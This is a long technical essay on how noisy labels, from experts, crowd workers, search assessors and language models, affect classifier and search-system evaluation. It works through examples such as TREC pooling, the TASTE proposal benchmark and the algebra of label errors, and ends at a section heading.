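Experts can know a subject thoroughly without knowing the category's definition. For example, the experts who labelled Elsevier's multi-label set knew the Sustainable Development Goals less well than Elsevier's own analysts. Experts are also expensive, so teams often use them only to check cheaper labellers.

Tsymbalov (2025), in *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation*, describes a company whose classifier sorts customers' support messages into about 250 kinds of request. Highly qualified experts created a benchmark by making 18,000 yes-or-no judgements of the classifier's answers and 12,000 choices among its five most likely answers. Language models and the company's regular annotators then labelled the same items.

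A language model had to match or beat the regular annotators on every measure of agreement with the experts. This standard is sensible because the model would replace those annotators. The 12,000 choices share a flaw with ImageNet. The experts could pick only one of the five listed answers or "unknown", so if the right answer was missing from the list, their label doesn't identify it. The company's earlier studies suggested that the right answer is seldom missing.

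### Language models as annotators

Language models can label a whole collection quickly and cheaply, and some now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas on qualities such as novelty and importance. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts', compared with 0.43 for a weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B. Agreement was lowest on soundness, both among the experts and between the experts and the models. Soundness was also the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another.

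The choice of prompt matters as well as the model. Tsymbalov compared having the models reason in writing before they answered with having them give only the answer. Immediate answers produced better labels. They also came with the probability that the model assigned to each answer, so the company could pass messages with uncertain labels to a person.

Two language models, or two prompts for the same model, can lead to different conclusions about which classifier is best. Suppose that 20% of a university's papers truly belong to a category. A lenient annotator model accepts 95% of members and 15% of non-members, and a strict one accepts 70% and 1%. A liberal classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a cautious one has 65% and 99%. If all their errors are unrelated once the true label is fixed, the results are:

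| Source of the labels | Share of papers in the category | Liberal classifier's F1 | Cautious classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 20.0% | 78.3% | 76.9% |
| Lenient model | 31.0% | 64.2% | 55.7% |
| Strict model | 14.8% | 62.2% | 63.7% |

The lenient model makes the university look twice as active in the field as the strict one does. It also exaggerates the liberal classifier's small lead. The strict model reverses that lead, even though it is the more accurate annotator here (93% versus 87%).

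Overall agreement with experts can hide this leaning towards yes or no, so *EmbodiSafety* also reports how often each model passes a response that the experts failed. A team can do the same with a small calibration sample labelled by experts. It should choose the annotating model and prompt before it sees any classifier's score, so that it can't pick the prompt that favours its own classifier.

### Disagreement as error or as information

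A majority vote treats the outvoted annotators as mistaken. Sometimes they are, but annotators can also disagree because a sentence is ambiguous or a picture is too blurred to identify. In those cases, the split between annotators is worth keeping because it contains information about the item.

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer, whereas a hard label records only the most common answer. *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) collects ten image datasets with several annotations per image. One contains the CIFAR-10 test images, with about 51 annotations each. Among images officially labelled "cat", the share of annotators who agreed with that label ranged from 4% to 100%. In the pig dataset, an average of 65% of annotations matched the most common answer for the image, so even a classifier that always predicted that answer would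 match a randomly chosen annotator only about 65% of the time.

Schmarje and colleagues score classifiers mainly by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the classifier's probabilities *q* are from the annotators' shares *p*:

divergence = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

It is zero if the two match exactly. Take a picture that 60% of annotators call a cat and 40% call a dog:

| Classifier's probabilities (cat / dog) | Against the hard label "cat" | Divergence from the soft label |
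|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | correct | 0 |
| 99% / 1% | correct | 1.18 |
| 45% / 55% | wrong | 0.05 |

The overconfident classifier does as well as the perfectly calibrated one with hard labels, but comes last with soft labels, far behind a classifier with a slight bias towards "dog".

Soft labels need many annotations, and they don't separate real ambiguity from carelessness. Schmarje and colleagues use "noisy" and "ambiguous" as synonyms because they often cannot tell which of the two made annotators disagree. If 40% of annotators said "dog" because they clicked too quickly, a classifier should not get credit for giving "dog" a 40% probability.

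Asking annotators to label the same items again helps to separate differences of opinion from inconsistency. Somebody who gives a different answer a month later probably didn't have a firm view. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of 17 crowd-labelled collections for sentiment analysis, in which annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels never exceeded an alpha of 0.8 and was sometimes below 0.5. A good deal of the disagreement in such collections must come from individuals' inconsistency, so it would be a mistake to treat all of it as a range of opinions.

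Other disagreements are stable and correlate with people's backgrounds. In 2023, Aroyo and colleagues released the DICES dataset, in which people of different ages, genders and ethnic groups judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe. In one part of the dataset, more than 100 people rated each of 350 conversations. The dataset includes every individual rating and the rater's background, so researchers can compare safety judgements between groups.

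When groups of annotators disagree about an item, the majority vote depends on whom the team recruits. If 30% of one group and 70% of another consider a reply unsafe, a large panel with four members of the first group for every one of the second will have 38% calling it unsafe. Reversing the proportions raises this to 62% and changes the majority label from safe to unsafe. A soft label would record the 38% or the 62%, which is better than recording only "safe" or "unsafe" but still depends on the panel. Keeping the individual ratings lets a developer choose which population the label should represent, a choice that collecting more annotations can't settle.

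### TASTE and the judgement of research proposals

Experts disagree a lot about which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) built a validation set from such judgements to test whether language models can evaluate proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote 135 proposals in groups of three. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each group. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

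The team recorded the discussions and had a language model classify the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one was unaware of earlier work, which are plain errors. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and 21% from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. More careful reading would not settle most disagreements of these last two kinds.

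Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other's preferences 53% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Baig and colleagues emphasise that agreement reached 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Most of that increase seems to come from confidence rather than discussion. Strongly confident preferences already had 59% agreement before discussion, and agreement across all confidence levels fell slightly after it, from 53% to 49%. The figures for strong confidence are based on only 65 to 76 comparisons, so the rise from 59% to 68% could easily be chance.

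The final set contains 92 pairs of proposals. Each pair's label is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart after discussion. A single researcher supplied 38 of the labels.

Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time, based on 85 pairs with ties left out. The proposals in most pairs came from different groups, so often no other researcher had scored both. The team therefore took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller, and checked which proposal had the better score. The estimate varies from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs they dropped to stop a few proposals from dominating the set. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, a summary of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong gives 83%. All these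 estimates may be a little high, because the team checked its filters by how they affected agreement in the same data.

Nineteen language models scored between 41% and 60%, with Anthropic's Fable 5 the highest; guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, and it is larger still because many pairs share a proposal. The scores are therefore too imprecise to rank most of these models. Small changes in the prompt also moved scores by as much as the differences between models. Fable 5 scored 60% whether it was asked to predict the researchers' preferences or give its own, while Opus 5 scored 51% when predicting the researchers' preferences and 62% when giving its own. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

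The models did worst on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same research question. The researchers had been told not to judge how well a proposal answered its question. The models were given the same instructions but often judged this anyway, and hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it matched only about 4 of the 18 labels. So part of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers comes from using a different criterion, much as ImageNet's workers would have given different answers if they had been asked a better question.

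Readers on LessWrong objected to the comparison with human performance. One pointed out that the researchers could discuss their judgements but the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that they or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

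A model could also score higher than 77%. Suppose that most researchers would prefer the same proposal in each pair, and that the label and the comparison scores differ from this majority preference equally often and independently of each other. For them to agree 77% of the time, each must match the majority preference about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A model that always chose the majority's preferred proposal would then score about 87%.

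Even that model might not be good at choosing research. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so the labels record only which ones these researchers liked. A model that disagreed with them because it correctly predicted the results would lose points. The scores show only that, in August 2026, the models predicted these researchers' firm preferences less well than other researchers did.

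## Noisy relevance labels

A relevance label records whether a document bears on a topic or query. Researchers use these labels to compare search engines. A classifier that matches papers to a Sustainable Development Goal also needs them, with the goal as the topic. Search researchers noticed in the 1950s that assessors often disagree about relevance, and have since run many experiments on how much this disagreement matters.

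Relevance labels are noisy partly because a query only briefly expresses what somebody needs. Al Harbi (2016), in *Studying Relevance Judging Behavior of Secondary Assessors*, notes that a document can match a query perfectly and still be useless because the searcher has already read it, it is out of date or its source is unreliable. The primary assessor, who thought of the topic, knows all this, but secondary assessors have only a written description. Some of Al Harbi's younger participants struggled with a topic because they had never heard of car phones. Others gave the correct label after misunderstanding the topic or the document.

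In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe et al., 2025), two people labeled passages for the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder). They interpreted the query in different but reasonable ways. One imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader who knew the medical terms and only wanted the types linked to cerebral palsy, and this labeler rejected nearly every passage.

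Relevance also comes in degrees. These passages had four possible grades ("non-relevant", "related", "highly relevant" and "perfectly relevant"), and annotators were unsure where one grade ended and the next began.

Finally, there are too many documents to judge. The passages came from a collection of 8.8 million. At ten seconds each, one person working without a break would need almost three years to get through them for a single query.

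### Pooling and unjudged documents

Search evaluations therefore label only the documents that some system has ranked highly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used this method, called pooling, since the 1990s in its TREC search competitions. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, describes the steps:

1. Assessors write the topics.
2. Each participating system returns a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents per topic.
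3. The organisers merge the top results, for example the first 100 from each system, and remove duplicates.
4. Assessors judge every document in this pool, without seeing which system found it or how highly it ranked.
5. The scoring program counts all other documents as irrelevant.

The last step can penalise a system that did not take part. Suppose a collection contains six relevant documents, R1 to R6. Systems A and B take part, and assessors judge the top five results of each. System C arrives a year later.

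| System | Top five results | Precision: measured / true | Recall: measured / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R1, R2, R3 and two irrelevant | 60% / 60% | 100% / 50% |
| B | R1, R2 and three irrelevant | 40% / 40% | 67% / 33% |
| C | R1, R4, R5, R6 and one irrelevant | 20% / 80% | 33% / 67% |

C is the best system but comes last because nobody has judged R4, R5 or R6. A's recall looks perfect because the pool contains only three relevant documents and A found all of them.

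To test how vulnerable a set is to this problem, the organisers remove the relevant documents that only one team found, score all the systems again, and see whether that team's systems fall in the ranking. Voorhees cites a 1998 study by Zobel, which found that TREC's pools had missed relevant documents but that the sets were not biased against systems outside the pool. The missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems.

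To compare two rankings, researchers usually calculate Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. If the first ranking is A, B, C, D and the second is B, A, C, D, they order five of the six pairs the same way, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

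A high tau can hide a large mistake about one system. In April 2020, 56 teams submitted 143 ranked lists to the first round of TREC-COVID, a competition to search new coronavirus research. The pools held only the top seven results from each contributing list. In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees rescored these lists after the second round had more than doubled the number of judged documents. When she ranked them by the share of relevant documents among the first five results, the old and new rankings had a tau of 0.945, but one list moved 33 places. *Bayesian System Inference On Shallow Pools* reports that it moved up, so the original labels had badly underrated it. Since 143 lists form 10,153 pairs, moving one list past 33 others lowers tau by less than 0.01.

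Pools have become less reliable as collections have grown. Parry and colleagues report that NIST discourages using one set from 2021 for this reason. According to *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025), the collection had grown so much that the judging budget ran out before assessors found a reasonably complete set of relevant documents.

Looking harder for relevant documents can make the bias worse. Some organisers have tried "bandit" methods, which choose the next document to judge from whichever system has recently supplied the most relevant ones. In an example from Voorhees, one system had 98 of a topic's 324 relevant documents in its top 100, and a third of the relevant documents in the bandit's set came from that system. She also compared a bandit method with a random sample that used the same number of judgements and was drawn at different rates from different ranks.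 When systems were ranked by precision in the first ten results, the ranking from the bandit's labels had a tau of 0.937 with the ranking from the full set of labels, and one system fell 11 places. With the sample, tau was 0.999 and no system fell more than one place.

### Different assessors, similar rankings

Assessors often disagree even when they judge the same pool. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested how this affects rankings, using 48 topics from an earlier TREC competition. A primary assessor and two secondary assessors independently judged documents for each topic. The overlap between two assessors is the number of documents both called relevant, divided by the number at least one called relevant. The primary assessor's overlap was 0.42 with one secondary assessor and 0.49 with the other.

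Those figures are too high for the full pool, because the secondary assessors judged most of the documents the primary assessor had accepted but only a sample of the rejected ones. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) extrapolates the results to the full pool and gets 0.30 and 0.35. Assessors still gave the same label to about 90% of the pool, since both judged most of the documents irrelevant.

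Choosing one of three sets of labels for each of 48 topics gives 3⁴⁸ possible complete sets. Voorhees ranked the systems using many of them. NIST's slide *Consistency* reports an average tau of 0.938 between the rankings. For 33 systems, which form 528 pairs, this means about 16 pairs changed order on average. Other measures and other kinds of assessors gave similar results.

Lesk and Salton had found the same pattern in 1968, with about 30% agreement on relevance. Al Harbi summarises their three explanations, one of which is that researchers average scores over many topics. Suppose that changing the assessor moves the gap between two systems by about ten points on a typical topic, in favour of either system. Over 48 topics, the average gap moves by only about 10/√48 = 1.4 points. Changing the assessor will therefore almost certainly not reverse a five-point lead, though it may reverse a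 one-point lead.

Lesk and Salton also thought that assessors disagree mainly about borderline documents, which tend to appear lower in the results and so affect scores less. Their third explanation is that precision and recall depend on where relevant documents rank relative to irrelevant ones. A system that puts both assessors' choices near the top will score well with either set of labels.

These explanations apply to comparisons. A system's score still changes with the assessor, so a published precision of 40% depends partly on who supplied the labels.

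### When the rankings change

Averaging over topics cancels out the effect of assessor disagreements only if they favour different systems on different topics. If one kind of assessor consistently favours one kind of system, adding topics will not remove that bias.

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three groups of assessors. "Gold" assessors were experts in the search task who had written the topics, "silver" assessors were experts who had not written them, and "bronze" assessors were neither experts nor topic writers. Agreement between the groups was low, and the search systems' scores and rankings differed slightly but consistently depending on which group's judgments were used. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze assessors may not be adequate substitutes for the other two.

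Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, studied how large, systematic errors by some assessors affect the methods of a TREC competition that used a very large number of topics with few judgements for each. Average scores were robust to these errors, but rankings could change a lot. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* adds that the rankings stayed stable with the simulated conservative assessors, who judged few documents relevant, but were disrupted by the liberal ones.

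Relevant documents are rare, which helps to explain the difference. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 documents in a pool are relevant. A conservative assessor who misses 40% of them and wrongly accepts none labels 30 documents as relevant, all correctly. A liberal assessor who finds all 50 but also accepts 10% of the others labels 145 as relevant, 95 of them wrongly. If those 95 tend to contain the words of the query, the labels will favour systems that match keywords.

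The same 2012 paper simulated two kinds of disagreement. In the first, the chance that a second assessor would reverse a label depended only on whether the document had been labeled relevant. In the second, it also depended on how highly the systems had ranked the document. The rankings of the systems were less stable in the second case, probably because the errors were related to the systems' output.

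Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment with newer systems, using 43 queries from a 2019 TREC competition. Unlike the older topics, these queries had no description of what the searcher wanted. Two new annotators from a group of eight search researchers judged documents for each query. When the four relevance grades were reduced to two, Cohen's kappa was about 0.3 with the original assessor included, and between 0.34 and 0.47 for the two new annotators alone.

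The overall ranking was again fairly stable, with an average tau of 0.88 or 0.90 depending on how Parry and colleagues combined the labels. They list 0.890 for Voorhees's study, which would make the old and new results about equal, but the newer rankings look somewhat less stable when compared with NIST's figure of 0.938.

Traditional keyword systems mostly kept their ranks, but systems that used large language models, or were trained on their output, changed rank much more. GPT-4o fell significantly when it reordered the results of a keyword search, but its rank changed less when a neural network supplied the initial results.

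Parry and colleagues also scored the new annotators as if they were search systems, by sorting documents by the annotators' grades and comparing the order with the original labels. They used nDCG@10, which adds up the grades of the first ten results, gives less weight to lower positions, and divides by the best possible total. The annotators' averaged grades scored 0.81, and the best search systems score 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scores much higher may have learned how the original assessors interpreted the queries.

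They suspect that this has already begun, because developers have spent years using these labels to choose and train models. The falls in rank fit that explanation but don't prove it. The new annotators may have read the queries in ways that suited the language models less well, which would lower those models' ranks even if none had been tuned to the old labels.

### Labels inferred from a proxy

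A cheaper approach is to infer relevance from signals such as clicks. But people can click only on results they are shown, and they look mostly at the first few, so an unclicked document may be highly relevant.

MS MARCO, a large collection of Bing queries, usually has just one passage marked as relevant for each query. Annotators chose it from a handful that Bing had retrieved. The usual score is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the marked passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. A system that puts an equally good unmarked passage first and the marked one second loses half its score for that query. Over thousands of queries, the ranking of systems may still be correct if this happens equally often to all of them. But if the marked passages tend to share words with the query because of how Bing found them, keyword systems have an advantage that adding more queries won't remove.

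Kashnitsky and colleagues explain that analysts built the 465,000-paper set for Elsevier's Sustainable Development Goal classifiers by finding specialised journals on each goal and treating their papers as relevant to it. Some of these papers have little to do with the goal. A journal about poverty, for instance, might publish an editorial notice or an article on survey methods.

An invented example shows what such a set can measure. A journal has 1,000 papers, all labelled relevant, of which 800 really are. Two classifiers each find 640 of those 800, but the liberal one also accepts many of the other 200:

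| | Cautious classifier | Liberal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers accepted | 640 of 800 | 640 of 800 |
| Irrelevant papers accepted | 20 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| True recall | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Measured recall | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| True precision | 97.0% | 84.2% |
| Measured precision | 100% | 100% |

Measured precision is useless here because every paper is labelled relevant, so accepting one never counts as a mistake. Combining journals for several goals supplies some negative labels, but many of these labels are wrong because a paper in a health journal may also be about poverty.

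Measured recall understates the true recall of both classifiers, but it can still be used to compare them if they accept similar shares of the irrelevant papers. In the table they don't, so the liberal classifier gets a ten-point lead that doesn't reflect better recall.

Elsevier's analysts had a partial remedy. If recall stayed low, they read about 50 of the papers that the query had missed and estimated how many were relevant. In the example, both classifiers miss 160 relevant papers. Counting only those as misses gives the cautious classifier a recall of 660/820, or 80.5%, and the liberal one 760/920, or 82.6%. This removes most of the liberal classifier's false lead, and the rest comes from the irrelevant papers that each classifier accepted, which nobody checked.

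The Elsevier set has two further biases. Analysts chose journals partly by how many papers the queries had already found in them, which favours those queries. They also searched the missed papers for new keywords and tested recall again, aiming for at least 60%, so they built the classifier partly from the same set that was later used to score it.

Elsevier's recall on the journal set rose from 54% for the 2020 version to 78% for the 2021 version. Some of that gain could have come from tuning, but recall on the separate multi-label set rose almost as much, from 57% to 78%, so the journal set seems to have measured this improvement fairly. It would be a poor basis for comparing Elsevier's queries with Auckland's or Aurora's, which were not tuned to these journals.

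### Language models as relevance assessors

Human judging for a typical TREC competition takes about six contractors two to four weeks, according to Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). Language models are much faster, but researchers disagree about whether the models' labels are good enough to replace human ones.

The best argument for using a language model's relevance labels is that they produce rankings of systems similar to those from human labels. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared NIST's manual process with three alternatives that used a language model to different extents. According to the summary in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), the model's labels and the reference labels produced very similar rankings overall, but less similar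 ones for individual topics. We would expect this pattern if many of the model's errors average out.

Agreement on individual documents is much lower. *TRUE* (2025) reports kappas of about 0.20 to 0.45 between language models and human assessors. That is not obviously worse than the agreement among Parry and colleagues' human annotators, although the studies used different documents and scales.

*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites taus of 0.8 and higher between system rankings based on models' labels and those based on people's. A tau of 0.8 means that one pair of systems in ten changes order. The paper also cites critics who argue that models cannot fully replace people because they often miss finer distinctions of relevance. In tests on Brazilian Portuguese collections, models' labels reproduced the human ranking for nDCG but not for precision or recall in the first ten results.

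Inaccurate labels can also produce a ranking that correlates well with the human one, so a high correlation is weaker evidence of label quality than it may seem. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) kept 256 initial human judgements and filled in the remaining labels automatically. Labelling all the remaining documents irrelevant produced a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking, for precision and recall in the first 50 results. (Spearman's correlation compares the positions of systems in two rankings and, like tau, has a maximum of 1.) Yet those labels agreed with the human ones less than would be expected by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.34.

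Language models did better, with alphas of 0.32 to 0.58, and small classifiers specialised for each topic reached 0.81 to 0.88. But the classifiers' rankings had a correlation with the human rankings only about 0.04 to 0.09 higher than the language models' rankings did, so a study that reported only rankings would have missed most of the difference in label quality.

A more serious objection is circularity. Many search systems now use a re-ranker, a model that reorders the first results by predicted relevance, which is almost the same task as judging relevance. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) warns that using re-rankers as assessors may bias the evaluation. Suppose people would accept seven of the first ten documents from a system built on model M, and eight of the first ten from a rival. If M supplies the labels, it may accept all ten documents from its own system and only six from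 the rival. The rival loses points wherever it is right and M is wrong, so a system that is better than the assessor can get a lower score.

This problem would barely lower tau. If 50 systems compete and the labels wrongly lift one from 20th place to first, only 19 of the 1,225 pairs change order, so tau is still 0.97 even though the winner is wrong. Soboroff advises against using language models for these labels at all.

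Human labels also have a ceiling, as the annotators' score of 0.81 shows. But developers often use the same few language models for both ranking and judging, while few systems are built from the assessor who supplied the human labels.

*LLMs as Assessors* proposes another reply, which is to let the model label the documents it is confident about and give the rest to people. This would save money, but nobody would check the model's confident errors, and a ranking system that used the same model would probably make the same errors. Topic-specific classifiers are less exposed to this problem because they can learn from human judgements on each topic, though they can also learn an assessor's mistakes.

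Researchers are also testing automatic assessors more systematically. *NormasTCU* (2026) compares labels from several combinations of model and prompt with human labels, and checks each combination's average bias and effect on the ranking of systems. TREC Auto-Judge (2025), a pilot competition, scores automatic assessors by the tau between their rankings and the official TREC rankings. Its organisers wanted to run it before commercial models had trained on the test data, since a model that had seen the official labels could reproduce them without being a good assessor.

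Those scores would be more informative if they also showed how far each system moved in the ranking. A team can check for circularity by having people label a random sample of queries, then comparing the system rankings produced by the human labels and the assessor's labels. If systems built on the same model as the assessor consistently rank higher with the assessor's labels, the team should not use that model as the assessor when choosing between those systems and others.

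## How label errors change accuracy and rankings

Whether wrong labels come from a hurried annotator, a misleading click or a language model, their effect on a classifier's score depends on how many there are and how often the classifier makes the same mistakes. If two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, both scores fall, but the better classifier should still come first. If one classifier shares many of the label errors, it can outscore a better one.

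Suppose a validation set has 10,000 papers, each labelled as a member or a non-member of one category, and 6% of the labels are wrong. Classifier A gives the wrong answer for 3% of the papers and classifier B for 5%.

### When the errors are unrelated

The scoring program counts an error whenever the classifier's answer differs from the label. With only two possible answers, they differ when exactly one of them is wrong. If both are wrong, they agree, and the program counts the answer as correct.

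Let *e* be the classifier's true error rate and *n* the share of wrong labels. If the two kinds of error are independent, their probabilities multiply:

measured error = *e*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *e*)*n*

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True errors | 300 | 500 |
| True errors on correctly labelled papers (counted) | 282 | 470 |
| True errors on mislabelled papers (hidden) | 18 | 30 |
| Right answers counted as errors | 582 | 570 |
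| Measured errors | 864 (8.64%) | 1,040 (10.4%) |

Both classifiers look much worse than they are, but A still leads. The formula can also be written as *n* + *e*(1 − 2*n*). The first term is the same for both classifiers, so it cancels out when we subtract one score from the other:

measured gap = (1 − 2*n*) × true gap

Here the factor is 0.88, which reduces A's lead from 2 points to 1.76. A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. At exactly half, the lead disappears because, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains, every label is then a coin flip. Angluin and Laird proved in the 1980s that if random errors affect fewer than half the examples, a learning program with enough examples can simply choose the rule that agrees with the most labels.

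B can still come first by chance on a small set, but independent label errors add little to that risk. They shrink the gap, but its standard error stays almost the same because only the papers on which the classifiers disagree affect the comparison, and wrong labels don't change how many of those there are. Matching the reliability of perfect labels would take about 1.3 times as many papers (1/0.88²), or 2.8 times as many if 20% of the labels were wrong.

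Estimating one classifier's error rate takes more data. Su lists only four earlier works on testing with noisy labels. In one of them, *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) assumed independence and a known rate of label errors. They calculated how many noisily labelled items are worth one perfectly labelled item, and found that the number can be surprisingly low for realistic error rates.

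A simple version of the calculation corrects the measured error for the known *n* and compares the variances of the two estimates:

noisy items per clean item = *m*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*n*)²]

Here *m* is the measured error. One clean item is worth about 1.5 noisy items for a classifier with a true error of 20%, 3.5 for A, and 8.4 for a classifier that errs on 1% of papers.

### When a classifier shares the label errors

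Without independence, we need one more quantity: *s*, the share of papers on which the classifier and the label are both wrong. These papers are part of both *e* and *n*, but the program counts none of them as errors:

measured error = *e* + *n* − 2*s*

If *s* is zero, the measured error is *e* + *n*. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of *e* and *n*, and at that maximum the measured error is |*e* − *n*|. A's measured error can therefore be anything from 3% to 9%, and B's anything from 1% to 11%. (These limits assume that *e* and *n* add up to no more than 100%.)

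Now suppose that 400 of B's 500 errors fall on mislabelled papers. B is then marked wrong on its other 100 errors and on the 200 mislabelled papers it classified correctly, so its measured error is 3%. If A's errors are still independent of the label errors, A's measured error stays at 8.64%, and B ranks well ahead of A despite making two-thirds more mistakes.

It takes much less overlap than that to reverse the order. Subtracting the two measured errors gives

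measured gap = true gap − 2(*s* for B − *s* for A)

B ranks first if the number of errors it shares with the labels exceeds A's by more than half the true gap, which is 100 papers here. A shares 18, so B ranks first if it shares more than 118. That is about 24% of B's errors, compared with the 6% we would expect by chance.

Lam and Stork also derived limits on the true error when the classifier and the labeller are not independent. By the same reasoning, the true error lies between |*m* − *n*| and *m* + *n*. B's measured error of 3% is compatible with a true error of 3% to 9%, and A's 8.64% with one of 2.64% to 14.64%. The ranges overlap, so even someone who knew that exactly 6% of the labels were wrong couldn't tell from the scores which classifier was better.

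The overlaps of two classifiers can differ by at most *n*, so label errors can change the gap in their measured accuracy by at most 2*n*. On this set 2*n* is 12 points, so a classifier that leads by more than that makes fewer mistakes on these papers. To tell whether a smaller lead is real, we need some evidence about where the label errors fall.

With more than two categories, a classifier and a label can both be wrong and still differ, and the program does count that as an error. The overlap then includes only papers where the classifier gives the same wrong answer as the label.

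### Where shared errors come from

Training on labels from the same source as the validation labels is a common reason a model repeats the validation set's errors. If annotators regularly put papers on disaster insurance in the wrong category, a model trained on their labels can learn to do the same, and its wrong answers will be scored as correct. Keeping the training and validation papers separate doesn't help, because the annotators make the same mistake in both sets.

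Label errors can change how classifiers rank on standard benchmarks. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten popular test sets. It compares models of different capacity, which is roughly their ability to fit complicated patterns. On originally mislabelled items, some higher-capacity models matched the wrong labels more often than simpler models did, but matched the corrected labels less often. The paper also reports that on ImageNet with corrected labels, the image classifier ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 if a large enough share of the images were originally mislabelled. A likely explanation is that the larger models had learned more of the labelling process's quirks from the training data.

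Classifiers and annotators can also rely on the same shortcut. If annotators accept every paper that mentions poverty, a query for that word is marked correct when it makes the same mistakes, even though the query wasn't based on their labels and they didn't use its results.

A language model that labels the output of a similar model is likely to make the same mistakes, as in the circular evaluations of search systems. Using several models as labellers may help less than it seems to. OpenTrain, a website that summarises research, describes a test of nine leading language models from seven families on three sets of sentence pairs. The nine models' combined votes provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

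Even random slips by annotators can produce shared errors if they are more common in one class. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 papers are members, and annotators miss a random 30% of them but never label a non-member as a member, which again makes 600 wrong labels. Classifier A makes 300 errors, all of them non-members that it accepts, and B makes 500, all of them members that it misses.

| | A (liberal) | B (cautious) |
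|---|---|---|
| True errors | 300 | 500 |
| True errors that match a wrong label | 0 | 150 |
| Right answers counted as errors | 600 | 450 |
| Measured errors | 900 (9%) | 800 (8%) |

B comes first because it makes the same kind of mistake as the annotators. The classifiers' errors are independent of the annotators' errors within each class, but this conditional independence is enough to preserve the ranking only if the annotators' error rate is also the same in both classes. In an earlier example, a strict language model's labels for papers favoured the cautious classifier for the same reason.

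Difficult papers can also lead classifiers and annotators to make the same errors, but this doesn't necessarily favour the worse classifier. If A fails only on the hardest papers, where annotators also make many mistakes, a larger share of its errors will match wrong labels than of the other classifier's. The ranking reverses only if the worse classifier shares enough more errors with the annotators than the better one does.

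### Why noise matters most near the ceiling

As classifiers improve, the labels account for a growing share of the measured errors. With 6% of the labels wrong and independent errors, the figures are:

| True error | Measured error | Share of measured errors caused by wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.4% | 13% |
| 10% | 14.8% | 36% |
| 5% | 10.4% | 55% |
| 3% | 8.6% | 67% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 86% |
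| 0% | 6.0% | 100% |

When a classifier's true error rate is 30%, most of its apparent mistakes are real. At a true error rate of 1%, about six in seven are label errors. Cutting the true error rate from 3% to 1% removes two-thirds of the real mistakes but lowers the measured error rate only from 8.6% to 6.9%.

A perfect classifier scores 94% on this set, so a classifier that scores higher must be reproducing some of the label errors. In the formula, the measured error falls below *n* only if *s* is greater than *e*/2, which means more than half of the classifier's mistakes must match wrong labels. Anyone who knew the rate of label errors should have been suspicious of B's 97% in the earlier example.

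If two classifiers each err less often than the labels, whose error rate is *n*, no measured lead can rule out a reversal of their true ranking. The lead would have to exceed 2*n*, but both measured errors are below 2*n*, and so is the gap between them. This happens in practice. Cormack and Kołcz report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from users or outside judges contain more errors than the output of the best spam filters.

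### One label each or a majority vote

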